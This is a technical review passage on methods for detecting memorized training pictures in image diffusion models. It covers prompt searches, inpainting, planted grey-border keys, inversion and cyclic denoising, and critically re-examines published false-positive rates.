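For text-to-image models, Ma and colleagues include a term for unnatural prompts in their theory, but their search penalizes only the noise. The prompt only has to be a blend of real token embeddings, so a search could score well with ordinary noise by putting information about the picture into the prompt.

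*Finding DoRI* shows how serious this problem can be when the prompt is unrestricted. Its search adjusts the prompt's embedding directly, using gradient descent on the noise-prediction loss for the target picture. It draws fresh noise at every step, so the final embedding should work from any starting noise. After 1,000 steps, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduced all 100 ordinary, non-memorized photographs tested, with SSCD similarities above 0.7. The embedding contains 59,136 adjustable numbers and the picture's latent code only 16,384, so the embedding has plenty of room to hold the picture.

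*Finding DoRI* therefore uses the length of the search to tell memorized pictures from others. Memorized pictures needed about ten steps, and non-memorized photographs needed about 500. Even images the model had itself generated from ordinary captions needed about 200.

Restricting the embedding did not work as well as restricting the number of steps. The embeddings of real prompts had a norm (a measure of their overall size) close to 250, and the largest norm the researchers could find was about 280. When they kept the norm below 280, the search still reproduced non-memorized photographs, but needed 2,000 steps. When they kept it below 220, the search needed 10,000 steps for those photographs but still reproduced memorized pictures within 50.

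The search was therefore stopped after 50 steps, when it reproduced at most 2% of non-memorized pictures. It was then run on models from which other researchers' methods had supposedly removed memorized pictures by deleting selected weights. After one such method, NeMo, the original captions brought back 20% of the memorized pictures, but the search brought back 99%. After another, Wanda, the captions brought back none, but the search brought back 72%. Most of the pictures were still in the weights, even though their captions no longer retrieved them.

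Those searches began from the picture's own caption, which an image owner may not have. For one memorized picture, the researchers also started from 100 random embeddings, and every search led to a copy within 50 steps. This suggests that an owner may not need the caption, but the researchers tested only one picture this way.

In a further check, the researchers kept the search the same but fine-tuned all of the model's weights so that the embeddings found by the search led to similar images instead of copies. A 50-step search then recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures. If the search itself had been supplying the pictures, changing the weights should have made less difference. The check isn't conclusive because the fine-tuning trained the model against this same search, which may have made the search fail without fully erasing the pictures.

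The 50-step limit is specific to this setup, because a different learning rate, model or starting point would change how far the search gets in that many steps. The model's own images also took fewer than half as many steps as ordinary photographs, so the number of steps partly reflects how easily the model makes that kind of picture. The comparison photographs mostly show everyday scenes with several objects, and a plain picture might well be reproduced in fewer steps. A tester should set the limit by running the search on unseen pictures that resemble the target.

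A short prompt made of real tokens avoids much of this difficulty because it can hold so little information. For suspicious pictures with low scores, Ma and colleagues searched for 20-token prompts using GCG, a method that tries replacing individual tokens and keeps the changes that help. The resulting prompts were strings of unrelated words and fragments. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 hold at most 312 bits, or 39 bytes, which is too little for the fine detail of a photograph. If ordinary noise and such a prompt produce a near-exact copy, the model must have stored the picture.

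This search stopped as soon as one of eight samples reached an SSCD similarity of 0.5. An image can reach that score without being a near-exact copy, so the tester still has to look at it. Failing to find a short prompt is also weak evidence that the model has not memorized the picture. *Finding DoRI* recovered nothing when it used GCG on the models with deleted weights, although its embedding search recovered most of the pictures.

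## Asking the model to fill in a hidden part of the picture

Searching for starting noise or a prompt that reproduces the target picture can encode the picture in the model's input. A tester can avoid this by controlling exactly what the input contains. The tester hides part of the picture, has the model fill in the gap (called inpainting), and compares the result with the original. The visible part takes the place of a prompt, so the test also works on an unconditional model, which takes no prompt.

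An ideal denoiser that has memorized 10,000 X-rays generates any one of them only once in 10,000 samples. If no two of those X-rays share a left half, showing the model one left half leaves a single possible right half, and it produces a copy every time. More generally, if the sampling is accurate,

chance of a copy, given the visible part = regeneration probability / chance that an ordinary sample matches the visible part

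If one in a million ordinary samples reproduces the training picture, and one in 100,000 matches its visible part, then one in ten of the model's completions is a copy.

A diffusion model needs no extra training for this. At each step, the program adds the right amount of noise to the target picture and pastes its visible part over the image it is generating:

xₜ₋₁ = mask · (the sampler's image) + (1 − mask) · (the target picture with noise added)

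The mask is 1 for hidden pixels and 0 for visible ones, so the model never receives the hidden pixels. This method only approximates true sampling given the visible part, but the filled-in part usually fits the rest of the picture.

### Recovering halves, faces and endings

In a 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues tried this on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with unconditional models. They hid the left half of each picture and generated 5,000 completions. To pick the ten best without looking at the hidden half, they computed the model's loss on each completed picture and divided it by the loss of a second model not trained on the original picture. The division removes completions that any model could denoise easily, such as plain ones.

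On average, the ten selected completions were much closer to the original when the model had trained on the picture. One example used a picture of a bird with the central 60% hidden. The ratio of losses was a better guide to the most accurate completions than the plain loss, but it hardly helped with a model that had not trained on the bird.

In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) ran a similar test on SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. They took 10,000 random pictures from LAION, a public collection of web images, and used an object detector to hide whole faces or large objects. Some of SDXL's fillings matched the originals almost pixel for pixel. SDXL's developers have not disclosed its training data, so these matches were also evidence that the model had trained on the pictures in question.

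However, Daras and colleagues gave the model each picture's caption, and the test did not seem to work without it, so it may not help an image owner who doesn't know the caption. When they added heavy noise to the pictures instead of masking them, they got near-copies without captions, but a noisy picture still contains traces of every part of the original.

Autoregressive image generators suit this test particularly well. They turn a picture into a sequence of tokens and predict each part from the parts before it, so a tester can supply the beginning and let the model complete it. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) first searched for pictures each model might have memorized by feeding in whole training pictures and measuring how well the model predicted their tokens. For each model, the researchers kept the five best-predicted pictures from each ImageNet class, 5,000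 in all, and then gave the model only the opening tokens of each.

A completion counted as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75. The largest model tested, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 of its 5,000 candidates. Two other models reproduced 36 and 5. Many of the copied pictures had unusual backgrounds, which may have made them easier to identify from the opening tokens. The method reproduced no pictures from the validation set, which the models had not trained on, so the opening tokens alone were probably not enough to produce a match.

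### Telling recall from a good guess

A model can fill a gap correctly without having memorized the picture. If a tester hides half of a clear sky, almost any competent model will paint the right blue. It may also restore one eye of a face quite well from the other. The hospital's X-rays are hard to test this way because the left side of a chest looks a lot like the right.

The same problem arises with tables of personal records, where researchers hide one value in a person's record and try to recover it using a model trained on the data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared such attacks with imputation, which predicts the missing value from its correlations with the other values, without using the model. Imputation beat three of the attacks and roughly matched a fourth, so the attacks succeeded mostly by guessing well from those correlations.

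One remedy is to run the same test on a second model that wasn't trained on the picture. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* with self-supervised networks, which turn images into lists of numbers rather than generate images. They trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet. They gave each network a piece of background from a picture that only one had trained on, and tried to infer the picture's main object from the images with the most similar lists. For one patch of plain water, the matches from the network trained on the picture pointed to a dam, while the other network's matches pointed to things commonly found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines.

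Meehan and colleagues counted a picture as memorized if only the network that had trained on it gave the right object. For one training method, more than 15% of the pictures met this test. Only the other network was right for under 5% of the pictures, which can only be luck. Since luck should help both networks about equally often, Meehan and colleagues concluded that the first network had memorized at least 10% of its training pictures. This estimate is sound for the whole collection, but up to a third of the pictures counted as memorized could be there by luck.

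### Hiding a random shade of grey

Kriplani and colleagues avoid the problem by hiding something that nobody could guess from the picture. Their method, SolidMark, adds a plain grey border to every training picture. The border's shade is the picture's key, a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The border is usually 16 pixels thick, and a user can crop it off generated images.

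The model then trains on the bordered pictures in the ordinary way. To test one of them, the program hides the border and has the model fill it in from the picture inside, which Kriplani and colleagues call outpainting. If the model takes prompts, it also gets the training caption. The program averages the pixels of the new border to get the predicted key k̂ and compares it with the true key k. The picture counts as memorized if

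|k̂ − k| ≤ δ

For example, if the true key is 0.62 and the prediction is 0.60, the picture passes at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 but fails at δ = 0.005.

Outpainting is awkward in a latent diffusion model because the border has no clean edge in the compressed image. So every ten steps, the program decodes the image, pastes in the known part and encodes the result.

This design avoids two weaknesses of ordinary inpainting. The picture's content gives no hint of the key, so the key is no easier to guess for a simple picture than for a complicated one. The answer is a single number, so the tester doesn't need to decide whether two images look alike.

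### Why the false-positive rate is known

Suppose the model has learned nothing about which key belongs to which picture. Whatever shade it predicts, the true key is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of a match is therefore the length of the interval from k̂ − δ to k̂ + δ, leaving out anything below 0 or above 1. This is 2δ for most predictions and falls to δ for a prediction of pure black or white. If the predictions are themselves spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is

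chance of a match = 2δ − δ²

At δ = 0.005, the false-positive rate for one query is at most 1%, however the model behaves. No test in the earlier sections has a guarantee like this.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why such guarantees are rare. It considers someone who wants to prove to a judge that a company trained a model on their data. A low loss on the data proves little by itself, and an outsider can't retrain the model with that data left out to see how the loss would change.

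Testing the model on other data instead can underestimate the false-positive rate for the target. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that never trained on the target has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen data. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other data, so it would appear to have no false positives, even though its false-positive rate for the target is 50%.

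Their solution is to draw the target at random from a set of N candidates before training. After training, the tester ranks all the candidates by how well they fit the model, and flags the target if it is among the top k. Then

false-positive rate ≤ k/N

If a model doesn't depend on which candidate was drawn, each of the N candidates is equally likely to be the target. At most k of them can be in the model's top k, so the target is among them with probability at most k/N. This bound holds even if the model strongly favours some candidates, because the random draw was unlikely to pick those. With SolidMark, the tester can rank 1,000 possible shades by their distance from the prediction. Treating a key among the nearest ten as evidence of memorization then gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

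The guarantee fails if the choice of target influenced the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the real name, because the web has so many pages about Harry Potter. A meaningless random shade is much safer, as long as nobody reuses it elsewhere.

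The idea of planting random secrets comes from research on language models. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) measures how much a model reveals about such a secret by its exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ (rank of the true secret)

With 1,024 candidates, a secret ranked first has an exposure of 10 bits, and one ranked in the middle has 1 bit. Researchers still use this measure, for instance in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants random codes in the data used to fine-tune language models.

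Nasr and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 diffusion model by planting pictures of pure random noise in its training set and ranking them by loss. Some reached the maximum exposure of 10 after appearing only twice. The test requires training just one model, but it measures how readily the model learns noise, which may differ from how readily it learns an X-ray.

### Checking the reported matches against chance

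Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that SolidMark has a false-positive rate but report the number of matches without subtracting those expected by chance. Their appendix gives the information needed to subtract them. The keys are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the main evaluations used 5,000 or 10,000 pictures, normally with one query each.

The table compares three of their experiments with the chance formula. In the first, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 LAION pictures. In the second, they trained an unconditional model on celebrity faces. In the third, they trained models on STL-10, a set of small labeled photographs, and compared a grey border with a grey square in the centre.

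| | Queries | Matches at δ = 0.1 | Matches at δ = 0.05 | Matches at δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | 5,000 | 950 | 488 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 5,000 | 1,085 | 557 | 68 |
| Unconditional model of faces | 5,000 | 924 | 466 | 37 |
| *Expected by chance* | 10,000 | 1,900 | 975 | 100 |
| STL-10, border | 10,000 | 1,879 | 977 | 81 |
| STL-10, central square | 10,000 | 1,927 | 1,011 | 107 |

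The expected numbers of matches are based on evenly spread predictions. If the model avoids very dark and very light borders, chance could produce up to 1,000, 500 and 50 matches in 5,000 queries, with standard deviations of about 28, 21 and 7.

The fine-tuned model did better than chance at all three thresholds, by at least 2.5 standard deviations even against the higher figures, so it probably recalled some keys. But chance alone would produce about 50 of its 68 closest matches, so a picture that matches at δ = 0.005 has only about a one in four chance of being a real case of recall.

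Even this surplus may be partly an artefact, because some shades will by chance have been slightly more common than others among the 5,000 keys. A model that learned to favour those shades would get more matches than the formula predicts without connecting any key to its picture. The tester can check for this by shuffling the keys among the pictures and counting the matches again, which keeps the model's predictions the same and breaks only the link between picture and key.

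The results for the unconditional model are more disappointing, because all three counts are slightly below the number expected by chance. Kriplani and colleagues nevertheless present them as evidence that SolidMark can measure memorization in such models. The model may not have memorized many faces. The result would then be correct, but it would give no evidence that the test can detect memorization when it is present. The hospital therefore has no demonstration that the method works for an unconditional model.

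The STL-10 results are also at chance level. Kriplani and colleagues conclude that hiding a central square detects slightly more memorization than hiding a border, but the differences are no larger than one would expect between two sets of random guesses.

Another experiment may show a much stronger effect, depending on how many queries it used. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model had 1,475 matches at δ = 0.1 with a 4-pixel border, compared with 1,010 with a 64-pixel border. The paper describes fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures for this experiment, but the caption for the results says "out of 10,000 images". If there were 5,000 queries, the 4-pixel border gave at least 475 more matches than chance could explain. With 10,000 queries, every thickness would be well below the 1,900 matches expected from evenly spread predictions. The lower number of queries seems more likely, since the result for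 the standard 16-pixel border (1,146) is close to the 1,085 in the table.

### Cropping, rotation and blur

A model might recall a border from the general subject of a picture or from its exact pixels. To find out which, Kriplani and colleagues altered the pictures slightly before having the fine-tuned model fill in their borders. The number of matches at δ = 0.005 fell from 68 to between 42 and 62. They conclude that the model relied on fine detail, and therefore that SolidMark measures pixel-level memorization.

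The counts after the alterations are about what chance would give, so the changes may have removed whatever real recall there was. But the original 68 matches were only about 18 more than chance would give, and a drop of that size could also be mostly luck.

Larger alterations also did not consistently do more damage than small ones, as they should have. Rotating the picture by one degree left 51 matches, and turning it upside down left 47. The lightest blur left 42 and the heaviest left 62. Cropping to 80% of the width and height left 58, while cropping to 20% of each, which removes 96% of the picture, left 50.

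At δ = 0.1, the number of matches stayed between 1,008 and 1,089 after every alteration. Every count, even the one for upside-down pictures, was above the highest number expected by chance. If the surplus came from memory of exact pixels, the alterations should have removed it. An uneven set of keys, which would be the same in every run, could explain why it persisted.

### Methods for reducing memorization

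Kriplani and colleagues also used SolidMark to re-evaluate four methods meant to reduce copying by altering the prompt. One adds noise to the prompt's embedding. The other three insert random words, random numbers or words repeated from the caption. In earlier tests by Somepalli and colleagues, these methods lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity by 4% to 16%.

SolidMark showed no meaningful improvement. Kriplani and colleagues suggest that a prompt mainly affects whether a model reproduces objects and people, while memory of exact pixels depends on the visible part of the picture.

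That may be true, but a count made up mostly of chance matches would hardly change either way. The reported percentages at δ = 0.005 fit a starting count of 55 matches, compared with 50 expected by chance. From that starting count, the changes are two fewer matches, three more, one more and none. Even a method that erased every real memory would have removed only about five matches.

### Pictures that appear more than once

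SolidMark gives each copy of a duplicated picture its own random border, so the model sees the same picture with several different borders and may learn none of them well. Kriplani and colleagues tested this by duplicating some pictures in groups of 50. They queried the model ten times for each picture and counted the picture as memorized if any prediction matched any of its borders.

This rule creates many more opportunities for a match by chance. A picture with five copies and ten predictions has 50 possible matches. The last two columns show the probability of at least one match at δ = 0.005, first if all ten predictions for a picture are the same and then if they are independent.

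| Copies of each picture | Reported, δ = 0.1 | Reported, δ = 0.05 | Reported, δ = 0.005 | Chance, same predictions | Chance, independent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 56% | 60% | 26% | 3% | 26% |
| 4 | 56% | 56% | 24% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 68% | 72% | 36% | 5% | 39% |

Kriplani and colleagues take the rising percentages as evidence that SolidMark detects the extra memorization caused by duplication, but the chance of an accidental match also rises with the number of copies, because each copy adds a key to match. None of the reported rates at δ = 0.005 is above the chance rate for independent predictions. The real predictions probably resemble one another to some extent, so the true chance rate lies between the last two columns, and we can't tell from the published figures whether the model did better than chance.

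Some of the rates also increase as the threshold becomes stricter. With three copies, 56% of pictures matched within 0.1 and 60% within 0.05, a difference of only two pictures in a group of 50. This increase is impossible for a single set of predictions, since any match within 0.05 is also within 0.1. The published procedure takes the threshold δ as an input and generates new borders each time it runs, so each threshold may have had its own set of random predictions.

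In a separate experiment, Kriplani and colleagues gave every copy of a picture the same key. They trained the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from scratch on 200,000 pictures, ten of which appeared 2,000 times each. Training made about 20 passes through the data, so the model processed each of those ten pictures with its border about 40,000 times. Four of the ten predictions were within 0.1 of the key, compared with about two expected by chance, and none was within 0.005. If the test can miss a key after that much repetition, a miss shouldn't reassure the hospital about an X-ray that appeared once.

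### What a planted key can and cannot do

The tester has to plant the key before training, so the image owner can't use SolidMark to test a photograph that a company has already trained on. A photographer could still add a random mark to new work before publishing it. The hospital could give every X-ray a key because it controls its training data.

If it then tested 10,000 X-rays at δ = 0.005, it should expect up to 100 false alarms. If it asked for ten independent predictions per X-ray and accepted any match, nearly 10% of the X-rays would match by chance. It would be better to average the ten predictions and compare the average with the key once, which keeps the rate at 1% or less.

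More keys per picture would lower the rate further. With three independent keys, the chance that all three predictions are within 0.05 is at most 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Kriplani and colleagues tried something similar by giving borders a random colour, which is three numbers instead of one. But the model mostly produced grey borders, so keys in separate places might work better than keys in separate colour channels.

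Recalling a key is also different from storing a picture. A shade accurate to within 0.005 carries less than seven bits of information. A model could link an X-ray to its border shade without being able to draw the X-ray, or it could reproduce the X-ray perfectly but get the shade wrong. A matching shade is therefore a reason to hide part of the X-ray itself and test whether the model can restore it.

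For a model that has already been trained, the tester can only hide the picture's own content. Zhang and colleagues argue that recovering a long passage of text can still be convincing, and offer a rough formula:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

If a model made 5,000 attempts to fill in a hidden face, a near-exact match would be strong evidence of memorization, because 5,000 is very few compared with the number of faces that could plausibly be there. The same number of attempts could easily produce the right patch of sky by chance. This reasoning assumes that the plausible outputs are about equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly.

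## Disturbing the picture and comparing what the model restores

A tester can disturb the whole target picture instead of hiding part of it, then let the model restore the picture and compare the result with the original. Two methods do this, and their findings seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion restores memorized pictures less faithfully than ordinary ones. Sharma and Martiniani found that some memorized pictures keep reappearing through thousands of rounds of heavy noise.

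### Denoising under an unrelated prompt

Jiang and colleagues generated images from prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and, partway through, replaced each prompt with a meaningless one such as "ata". When they did this from time step 600 onwards (the count runs down from 1,000 to 0), ordinary images hardly changed, but images from memorized prompts changed visibly, mainly in texture. The gap between the denoiser's predictions with and without a prompt also stayed larger for images from memorized prompts, even though the new prompt had nothing to do with the picture.

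Inversion-based Inference Perturbation (IIP) recreates this situation for an owner who has only the finished picture. The program encodes the picture and runs DDIM inversion with an empty prompt, but stops after 20 of the 50 steps. At that point, Stable Diffusion's noise schedule gives the picture a weight of about 0.65 and the noise about 0.76, so the layout and main objects are still there.

The program next needs a prompt that the model doesn't associate with any memorized picture. It takes the embedding of a random prompt and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

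average of ‖ε̂(embedding) − ε̂(empty)‖ + ‖embedding − empty embedding‖

The first term is the gap, averaged over steps 20 to 10 on versions of the latent code with some noise added. The second term keeps the embedding close to that of the empty prompt. Both terms would be zero if the two embeddings were identical, so the optimization has to stop before it reaches this optimum, or the method would reduce to denoising with an empty prompt.

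Finally, the program denoises the partly inverted picture under this embedding and takes two measurements. One is the sum of absolute differences between the latent codes of the original and restored pictures. The other is the average gap during denoising. A high value of either suggests memorization.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the same pictures as SecMI and PIA: 152 that Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces with an SSCD similarity above 0.7, 1,200 training pictures that score below 0.15, and 1,200 pictures outside the training set. They also tried three simpler ways of restoring a picture, all without captions: full DDIM inversion, inpainting with a grid-shaped mask, and image-to-image generation, which adds random noise to the picture and removes it again.

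| Test | AUC against other training pictures | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC against outside pictures | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDIM inversion | 0.938 | 38.8% | 0.943 | 39.5% |
| Inpainting | 0.671 | 0.7% | 0.628 | 0.7% |
| Image-to-image | 0.721 | 0% | 0.798 | 0% |
| IIP, distance from the original | 0.999 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 99.3% |
| IIP, size of the gap | 0.995 | 84.2% | 0.997 | 87.5% |

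At a 1% false positive rate against other training pictures, the distance measure caught 150 of the 152, while inpainting caught one and image-to-image caught none. Membership tests that disturb a picture have a similar problem. Qi and colleagues argue that the encoder of a latent diffusion model smooths away moderate pixel changes, so the restored versions of training pictures and unseen ones are about equally stable.

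Stopping the inversion early accounts for much of IIP's success in identifying training pictures. With an empty prompt instead of an unrelated one, stopping early raised the number identified from 59 to 121. Full inversion with the optimized prompt identified 101.

On generated images, however, the optimized prompt mattered far more. Jiang and colleagues compared images generated from 500 memorized prompts and 500 ordinary ones. Early stopping alone caught only 5.8% of the memorized images, the optimized prompt alone caught 73.0%, and the full method caught 86.6%. They suggest that the model can easily reconstruct its own images whether or not it has memorized them. Alternatively, early stopping may partly detect some other difference between the 152 training pictures and the comparison pictures, such as how much text or plain background they contain.

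### Altered pictures and partial copies

An owner's file may differ from the copy in the training set. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after random flips, rotations and colour changes, and report that the distance measure still caught 82.2% of the memorized pictures. However, their appendix gives exactly the same figures for unaltered pictures scored with a different distance, so one set is probably a mistake. The results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 don't have this problem, and they show the share caught falling from 87.4% to 85.3% after the alterations, a difference of four pictures in 190. The gap measure is less robust. On v1.4, the share it caught fell from 84.2% to 48.0%.

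This robustness is useful to an owner but a little surprising. If the score measured memory of one exact picture, mirroring or recolouring that picture should noticeably lower the score. Perhaps the model's memory of a picture extends to altered copies, or perhaps the score partly reflects the kind of picture rather than the exact one.

The method detects a smaller share of looser copies. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the SSCD cut-off to 0.5, they counted 743 pictures as memorized by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and detected 77.4% of them. At 0.4, they counted 1,626 and detected 68.9%. For Stable Diffusion v2.1, the share detected fell from 97.4% of 78 close copies to 48.9% of 1,676 loose ones.

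### Noising and denoising the picture repeatedly

Image-to-image generation adds noise once and removes it once. Cyclic denoising repeats this, starting each cycle from the previous result. The tester chooses the cycling amplitude γ, the share of the sampler's steps that each cycle covers. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026), which studies such chains in general, explains that a little noise changes a sample locally, while more noise allows global changes.

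Even two cycles of adding and removing noise can help reveal memorization. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained one denoiser on ten photographs of faces and another on 100,000. They added light noise to a face, denoised it, and repeated both steps. The ten-picture model restored its training faces both times, and the two results were only about 0.3 apart, although the noise had moved the picture by 8.1. Unseen faces also gave two similar results, but both were far from the original. The model had apparently turned each unseen face into one of its ten training faces in the first cycle and restored that same face in the second. A tester therefore has to compare the result with the target picture, because a model that gives a stable result may be restoring a different training picture.

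The 100,000-picture model moved both training and unseen faces back towards their originals, but its two results differed much more from each other. At light noise, a good denoiser can partly restore a picture that was not in its training data.

Sharma and Martiniani ran chains of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with an empty prompt, starting from photographs, images the model had generated, and pure noise. The DDPM sampler added fresh randomness in every cycle. To find persistent states, they looked for long stretches in which the latent code barely changed from the end of one cycle to the end of the next.

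The amplitude determined which images persisted. Between 0.1 and 0.4, chains ended in nearly uniform colour, saturated patterns or simple shapes. A few chains at 0.1 settled into stripes that drifted across the image and returned to the same position after a fixed number of cycles. Moderate amplitudes produced company logos and the placeholder images that shops display when a product photograph is missing. Higher amplitudes, from about 0.7 to 0.86, produced photographs of bags and furnished rooms. Close to 1, each cycle produced an essentially new image.

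In one chain at 0.86, the picture had a weight of only about 0.15 at the noisiest point of each cycle, against 0.99 for the noise. The chain still kept producing a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. It then switched to a room with a white sofa for about as long, left it, and came back. In each room, the furniture stayed the same while the pictures on the wall kept changing, so the model had memorized a template that many web images share, not a near-exact copy of one of them.

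Sharma and Martiniani also tested an unconditional CIFAR-10 model. At an amplitude of 0.39, a chain settled on a car and later on its mirror image, probably because the training program had flipped pictures at random. (Amplitudes are not comparable between the two models, partly because the models' noise schedules differ.)

They matched the persistent states to known pictures only afterwards. For Stable Diffusion they used reverse image search, which shows that a similar picture is on the web but not that it was in the training set. The evidence is stronger for the two rooms, because Somepalli and colleagues had already traced them to duplicated training pictures. For CIFAR-10 they compared the results with the memorized pictures that the 2023 extraction experiments had recovered from other models. They did not measure what share of all memorized pictures the method finds.

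### How a picture can survive so much noise

Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, show mathematically how a memorized picture can survive repeated noise. They assume an ideal denoiser that has memorized its whole training set and removes noise by sampling a training picture in proportion to how likely each is to lie underneath. Let dⱼ be the distance from the target picture to another training picture j, and let q = (1 − aₜ)/aₜ measure the noise relative to the picture. If a cycle starts at the target, then

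chance of returning to the target ≥ 1 − ½ Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 8q)

The chance of returning to the target is high when the other pictures are far away compared with the noise. In a set of 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures that Verma and colleagues used, the median distance to the nearest neighbour was about 10.3. Suppose all 2,047 other pictures were that close to the target. At aₜ = 0.47, where the noise slightly outweighs the picture, the chance of returning would be at least 99% per cycle. Over 100 cycles, this lower bound falls to about 40%. With a little less noise, at aₜ = 0.6, it stays above 99.9% over 100 cycles.

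Verma and colleagues found that cycling brings out training pictures that ordinary sampling misses, even though real denoisers are not ideal. For one unconditional model trained on 4,096 faces, 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies. After 500 cycles at an amplitude of 0.10, more than 30% of the chains had reached a training picture. Several chains can reach the same picture, so a few strongly memorized faces may account for many of them.

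### Why memorized pictures seem both fragile and stable

The two methods disturb the picture differently and measure different things.

| | Inversion-based Inference Perturbation | Cyclic denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Computed from the picture | Random and new in every cycle |
| Weights of picture and noise | About 0.65 and 0.76 | About 0.15 and 0.99 at γ = 0.86 |
| Prompt | Unrelated to the picture | Usually empty |
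| Rounds | 1 | Up to 10,000 |
| Measurement | Distance from the original, and size of the gap | Similarity between successive cycles |
| Sign of memorization | High distance or gap | A persistent state that matches a training picture |

DDIM inversion keeps most of the picture's information, so an ordinary picture comes back almost unchanged, and even slight damage to a memorized one is noticeable. The damage is mostly to texture and some colours, so a person would still recognize the picture. Cyclic denoising uses random noise, which destroys information. At high noise amplitudes, an ordinary picture soon turns into something else, and only content that the model itself supplies can last. A picture could therefore show slight damage after DDIM inversion and still survive cyclic denoising.

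The prompt probably causes much of the damage. Stable Diffusion's memory of a picture is often tied to a caption, and an unrelated prompt removes that caption's influence. The gap is also larger for memorized pictures, so guidance then pushes the image further from the original. But the prompt can't be the only cause, because stopping the inversion early worked well on training pictures even with an empty prompt.

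Sharma and Martiniani tested how much a memorized picture depends on its prompt. They cycled Stable Diffusion v1.4 at an amplitude of 0.78, running five chains for each of five prompts known to return memorized pictures. Once a chain had settled on the picture, they removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. They also added a guessed prompt for comparison.

| Prompt | Chains that kept the picture for 1,000 cycles without the prompt |
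|---|---|
| Ann Graham Lotz | 4 of 5 |
| Headline about Prince | 4 of 5 |
| Headline about Aretha Franklin | 1 of 5 |
| Headline about Netflix | 0 of 5 |
| Headline about Freddy Adu | 0 of 5 |
| "Abbey Road album cover" (guessed) | 0 of 5 |

With the guessed prompt, the model produced loose versions of the famous zebra crossing that varied from cycle to cycle, and these disappeared fastest once the prompt was removed. Sharma and Martiniani conclude that more strongly memorized pictures tend to be more stable without the prompt. Six prompts is a small sample for that claim, but the table shows that some memorized pictures depend heavily on their prompts and others don't.

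For an unconditional model, the first test may well work in reverse, with good restoration indicating memorization. Pavlova and Wei trained another denoiser on 100 faces, without prompts, and lightly disturbed both training and unseen faces. The model restored its training faces almost perfectly, while the unseen ones drifted further from their originals. If a hospital applied IIP's rule to such a model, treating poor restoration as a sign of memorization, it could flag unseen X-rays instead of memorized ones.

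### Starting from the target picture

IIP always starts from a given picture and needs no caption, so it suits the image owner. It needs a model that accepts prompts, so the hospital can't use the full method on an unconditional model. The tester must also be able to run gradient descent through the denoiser.

Cyclic denoising works without prompts or gradients and can start from any picture, but most published experiments used it to discover memorized pictures rather than to test a chosen one. It is also slow. Running ten chains of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion took Sharma and Martiniani from a few hours to eleven hours on one graphics processor.

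Verma and colleagues did test chosen pictures. They trained an unconditional model on 512 faces, took 20 of them, and moved each one a fifth of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the training set. They then ran 16 chains per face for 100 cycles at an amplitude of 0.05. They used two versions of the model, an early one that almost never produced copies and a late one that produced only copies. With the late version, 87% of the chains stayed close to the chosen face throughout, meaning within a tenth of its distance from its nearest neighbour. With the early version, none did. When they halved the permitted distance, only 3% of the late version's chains passed, so the result depends heavily on how exact a copy the tester requires.

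A shorter version of the test uses one cycle at each of several noise levels. Verma and colleagues add noise to ten copies of the picture, starting at 5% of the schedule and rising in steps of 5%, and denoise them with DDIM. They record the last level before the number of copies that come back looking the same drops below nine. During a model's training on 1,024 faces, a measure based on this level rose for the training pictures and fell for held-out ones. These are group averages, so they don't show how often the test would be right about a single face.

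A persistent output is evidence that the model has memorized the target only if it matches the target. Verma and colleagues trained a model on 8,192 CIFAR-10 pictures. An early version of the model produced no copies of them, even after 500 cycles, but at an amplitude of 0.05, 51% of the chains settled into persistent states, such as stripes and nearly uniform colour, that matched no training picture. This share fell to 1% later in training.

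A picture's failure to persist is also only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. The Netflix and Freddy Adu pictures failed in every chain, although Stable Diffusion reproduces both given the right prompt. Five failures out of five are also compatible with a survival rate of up to 45%. A picture may also fail because the amplitude is wrong. Verma and colleagues ran two chains from one image generated with a memorized prompt. The chain at an amplitude of 0.1 never reached the training picture, while the one at 0.9 settled on it from the 35th cycle.

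A chain can also move from a memorized picture to one that the model has memorized more strongly. When Verma and colleagues started chains from training pictures, the share that still matched any training picture fell sharply from 100%, and only some chains stayed at the picture they started from. For a hospital, a chain started from one patient's X-ray could therefore end at another patient's. That would be a serious finding about the second patient, but it wouldn't rule out that the model had also memorized the first patient's X-ray.

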